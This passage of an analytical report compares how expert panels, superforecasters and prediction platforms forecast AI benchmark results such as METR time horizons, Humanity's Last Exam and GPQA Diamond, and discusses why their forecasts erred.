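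The panel expected an even sharper slowdown after 2026. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the experts' two medians describe one path, the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take three or four years to more than double again.

### How long is the horizon now?

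METR could not easily measure later models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, though METR thought the advance was roughly on trend.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added much longer tasks, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

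Faisal does not give the success rate, but METR usually leads with the 50% horizon. Assuming Faisal's figure is a 50% horizon, two rough calculations give the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and a 40-hour week divided by 5.5 is about 7 hours. Alternatively, if the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April and doubled every 3.6 months, it was about 8 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Both results are at least twice the panel's medians for the end of 2026, and close to the length the median expert expected in 2030. These are estimates, because the ratio between the two horizons may differ on the new tasks.

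The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on which models METR tested. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable systems. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set then in use. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI progress and still overestimate the highest published horizon, because METR had not had time to test a model or lacked long enough tasks.

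The scale is uncertain too. For each task, METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for error in those averages, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. The median expert had predicted about the same growth, 2.3-fold, between April and December, so a change in METR's method could move the answer as much as eight months of predicted progress. An error in the human times would not excuse the forecasts, because the question was about METR's published figure and the starting record came from the same scale. METR had already corrected a statistical mistake in its horizons in March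 2026.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a better reason for expecting a slowdown. Fithian recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from the early growth could have overestimated later growth. Fithian's analysis came out in October 2026, too late for the panelists to use, and the 80% horizon still doubled from 1.5 to 3.1 hours, in the range where difficulty rises steadily.

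### Did the panelists change their minds enough?

In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, which it had not done before. Panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute compared the average answers of people who had completed both waves.

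| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose slightly, but about 15% of people raised their answers by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Superforecasters changed their answers the most, and by spring they nearly matched the experts. The events of those nine months may have persuaded them, or they may have given some weight to the experts' forecasts, which the institute had published in the meantime.

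264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves, about two thirds of those who took part in the first three. If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the comparison would leave out some of the downward revisions.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2040, and a surprising test result need not change it much. A panelist might reasonably conclude from the LiveCodeBench Pro result that AI was improving faster than expected, but that contest results are weak evidence of its effect on society. The time-horizon forecasts are better evidence of whether the panel had adjusted its expectations of AI's abilities. By April 2026 panelists had four months of evidence that AI had beaten their coding forecasts, yet they still expected less growth than recent measurements suggested. They may have raised their expectations since 2025, but not enough to match those measurements.

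That comparison uses two different tests, so it cannot show how much any individual's expectations changed. Asking the same people to forecast the FrontierMath score again would show this, but the institute had not done so by the eighth wave, and the best score is now so near the ceiling that asking would reveal little. A new test on which AI still scores low would be more useful, provided the institute asked about it at least twice before AI solved most of it.

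### The scenario question

Critics of the panel have focused on a first-wave question about AI progress in general, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey had instead asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal, a writer on the forum, then explained it.

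These questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share that the expert should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would think the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. If the experts answered the question as written, the published 23% could therefore be far above their real estimate of that chance.

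Many respondents probably didn't answer the question as asked. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a probability. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions, which can no longer be separated.

The institute corrected its paper, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the error did not greatly affect the five main findings. titotal accepted that the criticism concerned one question out of 18, but noted that it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. The proposed remedy was to ask for the probability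 directly, so that readers would see the experts' actual opinion, and to add a separate question that the institute could score for accuracy.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who took this scenario as the least that could happen may have given higher answers as a result.

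The benchmark questions don't have this fault. Panelists gave a median and a range for the highest score by a given date, and a published result settles the answer without a panel vote. The confusion over scenarios therefore cannot explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, although a set of 15 problems and METR's choice of models create other difficulties.

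A separate dispute concerned how the institute summarised the fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the institute's February 2026 post left out the nuance of the full report, and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and argues that the best approach combines them with AI, so it has a stake in how people read the answers. Its complaint does not affect how accurate the forecasts will turn out to be.

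## How did prediction platforms do on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA?

The expert panel forecast each test within a few weeks. Metaculus and Manifold kept questions about Humanity's Last Exam open for most of 2025, so their forecasts also show how expectations changed as new models came out. Most of the platforms' forecasts were too high, but by how much depends on whether a system may search the web. The main GPQA forecast looks almost perfect because OpenAI had already announced the score.

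### How a platform arrives at its number

Metaculus combines each forecaster's latest distribution into one and displays the median as the community prediction. It gives newer forecasts more weight: the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 24 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 49 times the weight of the oldest, and the five newest have about half the total weight. The community prediction can therefore reflect recent news even if most people never update their forecasts, but a few recent forecasters can also shift it. Metaculus has also published a second estimate, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the combined probability further from 50%.

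A forecast on Manifold is the price of a share. Traders buy shares from an automated pool, and each purchase raises the price of the next share, with larger increases when the pool holds little money. The price doesn't change until someone trades again, so traders will correct a wrong price only if enough of them are watching.

Manifold's market *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* covered Humanity's Last Exam. On 11 April 2025, 11 people had traded and the price for 2025 was 18%. Five days later, one more person had traded and the price was 26%, although the total traded had risen only from 1,610 to 1,635 units of play money. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 units. OpenAI released o3 that month, so the buyer may have had a good reason, but a very small bet had moved the forecast by eight points.

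The same market implied a 48% chance of reaching 85% before 2027. On the same day, Manifold's *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark* (2025), which had five traders, implied a 76% chance. If both markets resolved the same way, a trader could have bought "yes" in the first for 0.48 and "no" in the second for 0.24, and collected 1 whatever the outcome.

Some benchmark questions attract few forecasters on other platforms too. By June 2026, 30 people had answered Metaculus' question *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores*, which covers GPQA, although 739 had answered one about ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* drew 23 forecasters, compared with a site average of 136.

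Some small crowds forecast well and others missed by a wide margin. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), open for eight days that February, collected forecasts from 10 people for RE-Bench at the end of 2025. They estimated 1.45, while respondents to the much larger AI Digest survey had estimated 1.1. The official result was 1.13. The 17 people who answered Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, about the winning score in the same ARC contest, did better, giving a 54% probability to the correct one of eight ranges.

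### What was the best score at the end of 2025?

The January 2025 paper *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4%, but it could not read images, so it was tested without the roughly 14% of questions that need them.

These scores were low partly because the organisers tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. A new model with different weaknesses would therefore score somewhat higher without being more capable. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

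The paper also called it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025. This is weaker than a forecast because it gives no probability and no result could prove it wrong. *Nature* accepted the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), five weeks before the end of 2025. The journal version reports a best score of 25.3%, for GPT-5, and omits the 50% statement.

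Whether any system passed 50% depends on which results count. According to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the highest score listed by the Center for AI Safety on 2 February 2026 was 38.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro. A record can't normally fall, so the Center's highest score at the end of 2025 was no higher.

Models score higher on Humanity's Last Exam when they can use tools. OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses the web, scored 26.6% in early 2025. In July, xAI announced that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of its model on each question, had scored 44.4% on the full exam with web search and code, and 50.7% on the questions without images. The best score of 2025 was therefore 38.3% without tools, at least 44.4% with them, or more than 50% with them on only the questions without images.

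To limit the benefit of searching, Scale AI ran models with web search on the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, had people check the suspicious ones, and removed any whose answers were easy to find. The exam shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500, so forecasters who started from the earliest scores were relying on results from a slightly different test.

### Forecasts for 2025

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) asked about the full exam, so scores on the text-only questions alone didn't count. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* (2025) sold shares in thresholds such as "above 50%", while its *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* sold shares in ten-point ranges. The Manifold medians below are estimates that assume the probability is spread evenly within each range. The last column compares each forecast with the Center's 38.3%.

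| Forecast | Date | People | Median | Points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | spring 2025 | 14 | 64.6% | 26 |
| Manifold, thresholds | May 2025 | 55 | about 53% | 15 |
| Manifold, ranges | May 2025 | 66 | about 44% | 6 |
| Metaculus | mid-2025 | 24 | 55.4% | 17 |
| Manifold, ranges | August 2025 | 77 | about 53% | 15 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 54 | 51.9% | 14 |
| Metaculus | late October 2025 | 60 | 50.1% | 12 |

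If scores with tools count, the result was at least 44.4%, so the Metaculus crowd's October forecast of 51.9% was at most 7.5 points too high. If only scores without tools count, the forecast was 0.55 too high in log odds. That error is as large as the AI Digest survey's on SWE-bench Verified, even though the survey's respondents were forecasting a year ahead and the Metaculus crowd only about two months.

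In May, one Manifold market put the chance of a score above 50% at 55%, and the other put it at 37%. That is a large gap for nearly the same event. The rules differed slightly, since one market accepted "other credible sources" and the other relied on Scale AI's leaderboard as long as it was up to date.

New models moved these forecasts in both directions. Between May and August, after xAI's announcement, traders in the ranges market raised the chance of 50% or more from 37% to 57%. The Metaculus median drifted down over the year. It also moved without new forecasters, standing at 55.4% at one point and 49.3% at another with 24 forecasters both times. In November Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 13 points, but little time remained for another large jump. By 6 December traders in Manifold's thresholds market gave a score above 50% only an 11% chance. The average score displayed on the market was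 then −16%, probably because the site's formula covered only the thresholds still open.

A forecaster in October could instead have extended the trend in scores. On the full exam without tools, o1 scored 8.0% in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 25.3% in August 2025. A straight line through those scores reaches about 36% at the end of 2025, or 43% if drawn in log odds. Both are closer to 38.3% than the Metaculus median was. With tools, a straight line through the scores of Deep Research and Grok 4 Heavy reaches about 64%.

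The middle half of the October distribution on Metaculus ran from 40.1% to 62.5%, nearly the whole gap between those two trends. Some forecasters probably had one kind of score in mind and some the other. If so, the median of 51.9% was partly a compromise between two readings of the rules, which makes it a weaker measure of how good people expected the models to be.

### Forecasts for 2026

Good Judgment Open opened its question about the Center's list on 6 February 2026. The first published crowd forecast gave a 34% chance of a score from 50% to 55%, 45% for 55% to 65%, and 21% for 65% to 75%, which implies a median of about 59%. A day earlier, the site had shown exactly one seventh for each of the seven ranges, as it would before anyone had answered, so this first forecast probably came from one person or a few.

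Scores rose quickly. Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% in April without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and had another model check the transcripts and mark an answer wrong if Mythos had looked it up. In June *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported 53% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score the testing firm Artificial Analysis had recorded, even though the model refused 9% of the questions. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

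Market prices followed scores on Humanity's Last Exam only loosely. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* showed prices from about May that implied a 63% chance of a top score of at least 55% and about a 40% chance of at least 65%. The implied median was about 61%, and a model using tools had already scored higher. The commentary beside the prices listed current models at 3% to 13%, which was more than a year out of date.

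Traders may have had a good reason for the low prices, because they were betting on what a particular leaderboard would show. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* was based on Scale AI's leaderboard on 30 June. The price for 55% was 4 cents on the dollar, and a related market implied a 23% chance that a Claude model would reach 45%, although Anthropic had reported a score of 56.8% in April. People who bought "no" were mostly forecasting that Scale AI would not list a newer model in time.

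The Good Judgment Open question closes on 18 December 2026. If the Center lists a score near 74%, the first forecast was about 15 points too low, and a score of 75% would fall in a range to which that forecast assigned zero probability. If the Center lists only scores without tools, the error could be much smaller. The two markets on a score of 85% by the end of 2026 look too high, particularly the one giving it a 76% chance, since the best reported score in November was 11 points short.

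The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses it and lists the original exam as a legacy test. In October 2026, the firm found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the refined set.

### GPQA

Few people have made organised forecasts of GPQA scores. The AI Digest survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* included no questions on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the platforms' GPQA questions concern GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the 448-question test.

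| Forecast | People | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, best score in 2024, at close | 31 | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Metaculus, best score in 2025, as of October 2025 | 21 | 93% | 93.8% |
| Metaculus, best score in 2026, as of October 2025 | 21 | 98.2% | 96.4% by October 2026 |
| Manifold, first year with a score of 95% | 6 | 67% on 2026 | 2026 |

*What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) was part of a series that Metaculus ran with the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard. When the question opened in March 2024, the best system, based on Claude 3 Opus, had scored 59.5% by taking the most common of 32 answers to each question. Experts in each subject had scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. According to CodeSOTA's *GPQA*, o1-preview then scored 78%, passing the experts, and in December OpenAI announced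 87.7% for o3. The crowd's final forecast of 87.6% only repeated that announcement, much as its last forecasts for MATH and MMLU had repeated known scores.

The same flaw affects any track record that uses closing forecasts. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* calculated an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 over the whole life of the site's questions, against 0.092 at resolution. Another question in the Harvard series, *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024), about a test for AI assistants, closed at 65%, and the result was 65.12%. Late forecasts can still be far off. In *Question Answering on Long Texts by 2025* (elifland, 2022), the final forecast was 80.6% and the result was 69.7%. This may be because companies seldom announce scores on that test, so forecasters had less news to follow.

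The 2025 forecast was more impressive because it was much closer than a simple trend. In July 2025 the best known GPQA score was 88.4%, less than a point above o3's score from the previous December. A straight line through the two would have reached about 89% by the end of the year. In October, 21 Metaculus forecasters predicted 93%. The year's best score was 93.8%, which Google reported in November for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length. The forecast was 0.8 points too low, while the trend was 4.8 points too low. This is a single result from a couple of months ahead, so it doesn't show whether forecasters generally predict GPQA well, or whether they tend to expect too much or too little.

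The choice of tester affects scores less on GPQA than on FrontierMath. Epoch AI measured Grok 4 at 87%, compared with the 87.5% xAI reported, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%, compared with Google's 86.4%. Both differences were within the margin of error. But small differences can decide a question about a threshold. The six traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) favoured 2026. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, just below the threshold, while Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) measured the same model at 95.45%, just above it. Lists of scores can also be misleading. AI Stats gives GPT-5 Pro 92.8% in August 2025, but it inferred that figure from a model released seven months later.

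Forecasters may have been slightly too optimistic about GPQA Diamond scores for 2026. They predicted 98.2%, while the best result among Epoch AI's own runs was 96.4% in October, according to LLM Reference, which republishes them. On the test's 198 questions, the forecast allows three or four wrong answers, and the October result had about seven. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, so a better model might come out before the deadline without anyone measuring it.

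## Do superforecasters or AI researchers predict benchmark scores better?

Prediction platforms pool forecasts from anyone who takes part, so they are little help in comparing superforecasters with AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to both groups at the same time. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI questions, although both groups expected too little progress. The institute has repeated the comparison since, and by 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts.

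### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

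Most of the 172 questions were about events decades away, but 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results and highlights four questions about AI. Two were about the best scores on MATH and MMLU, the tests from Steinhardt's 2021 contest, and a third was about QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The fourth was about the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025.

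The table gives the probability that each group placed on what actually happened, so higher is better.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts gave the true outcome at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did on every question. The comparison is fair because both groups were given the same score ranges, though whether 25% is a good forecast depends on how finely the organisers divided the possible scores. Both groups thought the olympiad outcome was very unlikely.

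By 2023, there were signs that AI experts were predicting benchmark scores better than superforecasters. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with the Metaculus crowd's, made a year later. He looked at the 95th percentile of each tournament group's forecast, the score the group thought the record had only a 5% chance of passing. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of passing the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, compared with about 15% and 30% for the AI experts' 95th percentile. The experts gave narrower ranges but looked better because their ranges were higher. They still appeared overconfident.

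### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th.

Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI but made up for it on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters' errors were smaller. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change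 than experts in both areas, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

Under the logarithmic score, the experts' lead on the four AI questions is ln(21.4/9.3) + ln(25/7.2) + ln(43.5/20.1) + ln(8.6/2.3), or about 4.17. That is 0.12 per question when spread over the other 34 questions, so superforecasters could have made up the difference by giving 90% to the actual outcomes on those questions where experts gave 80%. The institute's own accuracy measure may weigh errors differently, but under most scoring rules many small advantages can cancel a few large losses.

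The overall tie is between superforecasters and experts from several fields, not just AI researchers. The institute scored experts on questions in their own fields, so the experts who did better on MATH were probably different people from those who did worse on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the 38 questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. For example, a forecaster might give each of a series of unlikely events a 5% chance, while the no-change rule gives 0%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster scores 0.0025 and the rule scores 0 for each event that does not happen. For each event that does happen, the forecaster scores 0.9025 and the rule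 scores 1. The rule therefore has the better average score unless more than about one event in 40 happens, even though 5% may be a sensible estimate.

The trend rule has a similar advantage with slow-moving quantities. People tend to depart from a trend when they have a reason to expect a change, as with green hydrogen, which seemed about to become cheap. The no-change rule's success came from subjects other than MATH, where it would have done badly because the record rose from about 7% when the tournament began to 69.6% a year later.

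The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

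### What four AI questions can establish

If the two groups were equally skilled and the four questions were independent, the experts would have done better on all four about one time in 16 by chance. But rapid improvement in language models drove the results on all four, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

The results also can't distinguish knowledge of AI from a general expectation of fast change. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have done well on all four AI questions without understanding AI any better than a superforecaster. This is a real possibility because the climate experts also expected more change than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were further off.

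The number of AI experts was probably small too. Hadshar counts five to nine AI specialists and about 30 superforecasters on questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the expert forecast a lot.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's Hypermind contest to argue that superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress after machine-learning researchers had improved. But they count the contest's entrants as superforecasters, and it was apparently open to anyone. Without those entrants, the evidence that superforecasters did worse in 2022 comes mainly from the tournament. It is reasonable to conclude from the tournament that both groups expected too little from AI and that superforecasters expected less than researchers did. How large the gap would be on new AI questions is much less certain.

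The Forecasting Research Institute also found that accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant. A correct forecast about MATH in 2024 is therefore little reason to trust someone more on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### When the experts know biology, not AI

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts in a test's subject rather than in AI. The 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a virology knowledge test. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too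 late.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers compared AI with human specialists only after collecting the forecasts, so the participants may not have known how close AI already was to the threshold. They would probably have given earlier dates if they could have looked up both scores. Even so, neither knowledge of biology nor a strong forecasting record was enough for them to see that AI was about to reach the threshold.

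Superforecasters did better in a later study, in which most people's predictions were too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a trial with 153 novices. The organisers gave one group internet access and the other internet access plus AI models from mid-2025, then counted how many in each group completed a set of laboratory tasks.

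| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, 10 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

The virologists' error was larger mostly because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. The two groups expected similar help from AI, with virologists predicting that it would add about 10 percentage points to the success rate and superforecasters about 8. Experts can find it hard to imagine how difficult their work is for a beginner, which may explain why the virologists overestimated novices.

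The samples were small, and the difference between superforecasters and all the experts combined was not statistically significant (p = 0.24 for the group with AI). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the responses, in more than 75% of samples superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for both groups of novices, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The trial measured novices' success, not benchmark scores, so it is only indirect evidence about benchmark forecasting. But it counts against the idea that subject experts generally forecast better than superforecasters when AI is involved.

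### The gap narrows, then reverses

In the 2025 pilot study that METR ran with the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters largely agreed about the only benchmark involved, RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. Many in both groups expected AI to saturate it by 2027. Participants said a score above the best human results would therefore hardly change their views. One participant thought a score of 1.4 was at least 50% likely, but warned that developers would train to the test, perhaps unintentionally, and that the resulting skill might not carry over to other work.

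The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median expert saw a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would acquire that ability soon. A far larger gap remained on extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. Superforecasters gave each of the study's four extreme events less than a 0.5% chance, while experts gave each more than 18%.

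In the summer of 2025, the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still expected slightly less progress than its experts did. By early 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to pass some milestones sooner than the experts did. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, although the two groups gave almost the same forecast for the end of 2026.

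Rough estimates from METR's latest results suggest that AI has already reached a time horizon of eight hours. If so, both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and the experts underestimated it more than the superforecasters did.

Todd ranked the groups differently in October 2026, after reviewing 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The two findings are compatible because Todd's period began in early 2025, before superforecasters had revised their expectations. Their earlier forecasts could have made their overall record worse even if their later forecasts were better.

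Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. They expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. As Good Judgment pointed out in its dispute with the institute, many of them thought the test would flatter AI:

- The score to beat comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, and a statistical adjustment for difficulty has to bridge the gap.
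- Many questions concern weather, sport or financial prices, where access to data matters more than judgement.
- The institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass the mark by luck.

On the questions taken from prediction markets, superforecasters scored 0.40 soon after the survey, while the best AI system scored 0.59 (lower is better). One superforecaster thought the last improvements would be "brutally hard for AI".

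These objections are a good reason to be cautious about reading the 2028 date as optimism about AI. They also suggest that superforecasters can forecast benchmarks well when they know how a test works. On ForecastBench they are the domain experts, since they supplied the human score and could see which features of the test would let AI pass it early. AI researchers have a similar advantage on MATH or FrontierMath because they know which training methods suit the test and what companies are likely to try next.

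### Why did superforecasters expect less in 2022?

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate (how often similar events happened in the past) and then adjust for the case at hand. This works well for wars and elections, where dramatic change is rare. In 2022 it probably led them to treat fast AI progress as a temporary exception. Hadshar reports that some tournament participants objected that arguments from recent progress gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view.

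The tournament results fit this explanation, since superforecasters expected less change in both AI and climate technology. The 2026 forecasts fit it less well, because a general preference for slow change should have led superforecasters to predict a later date than experts for the eight-hour horizon too. Perhaps superforecasters chose a different base rate in 2026. By then METR had published several years of measurements showing steady growth, and extending that series is also a way of using a base rate. In 2022 most AI tests had no such series, so forecasters looking for precedents had to choose between the long history of slow progress in AI and a short run of sudden jumps.

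At least one large error came from lack of knowledge. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Google's Minerva had already scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, around the time the first forecasts were due. The superforecasters had either missed the result or run out of time to use it, but the experts did not make this mistake. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially in the final stage. By then, at least one participant had read about the 2021 contest and taken it as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

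After four months of discussion with experts, the superforecasters still gave less probability than the experts did to the scores that AI reached. They may have lacked the background to judge the experts' arguments, or they may have discounted them because enthusiasts often overestimate their own field. Such skepticism worked well for them in forecasting climate technology.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier findings that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field and that superforecasters' skill does not necessarily carry over to a new field. People with both subject expertise and forecasting skill may do best. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th, according to Epoch AI. However, two people are weak evidence, and the survey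 did not compare superforecasters with experts as groups.

Incentives are a weaker explanation of the gap, because the tournament rewarded both groups for accurate forecasts and good written arguments. For questions about dates as distant as 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This could encourage people to move towards the views they expect others to hold, but it applied to both groups. Effort is a more plausible difference in the later surveys. The median superforecaster on the expert panel spent about twice as long on each survey as the median expert, despite being paid half as much for it, which may have helped superforecasters catch up.

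The comparison also depends heavily on who counts as an expert. METR and the institute invited people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. The other three apparently had no such research background, so the study partly compared superforecasters with other forecasters. METR warned that the eight did not represent AI experts in general.

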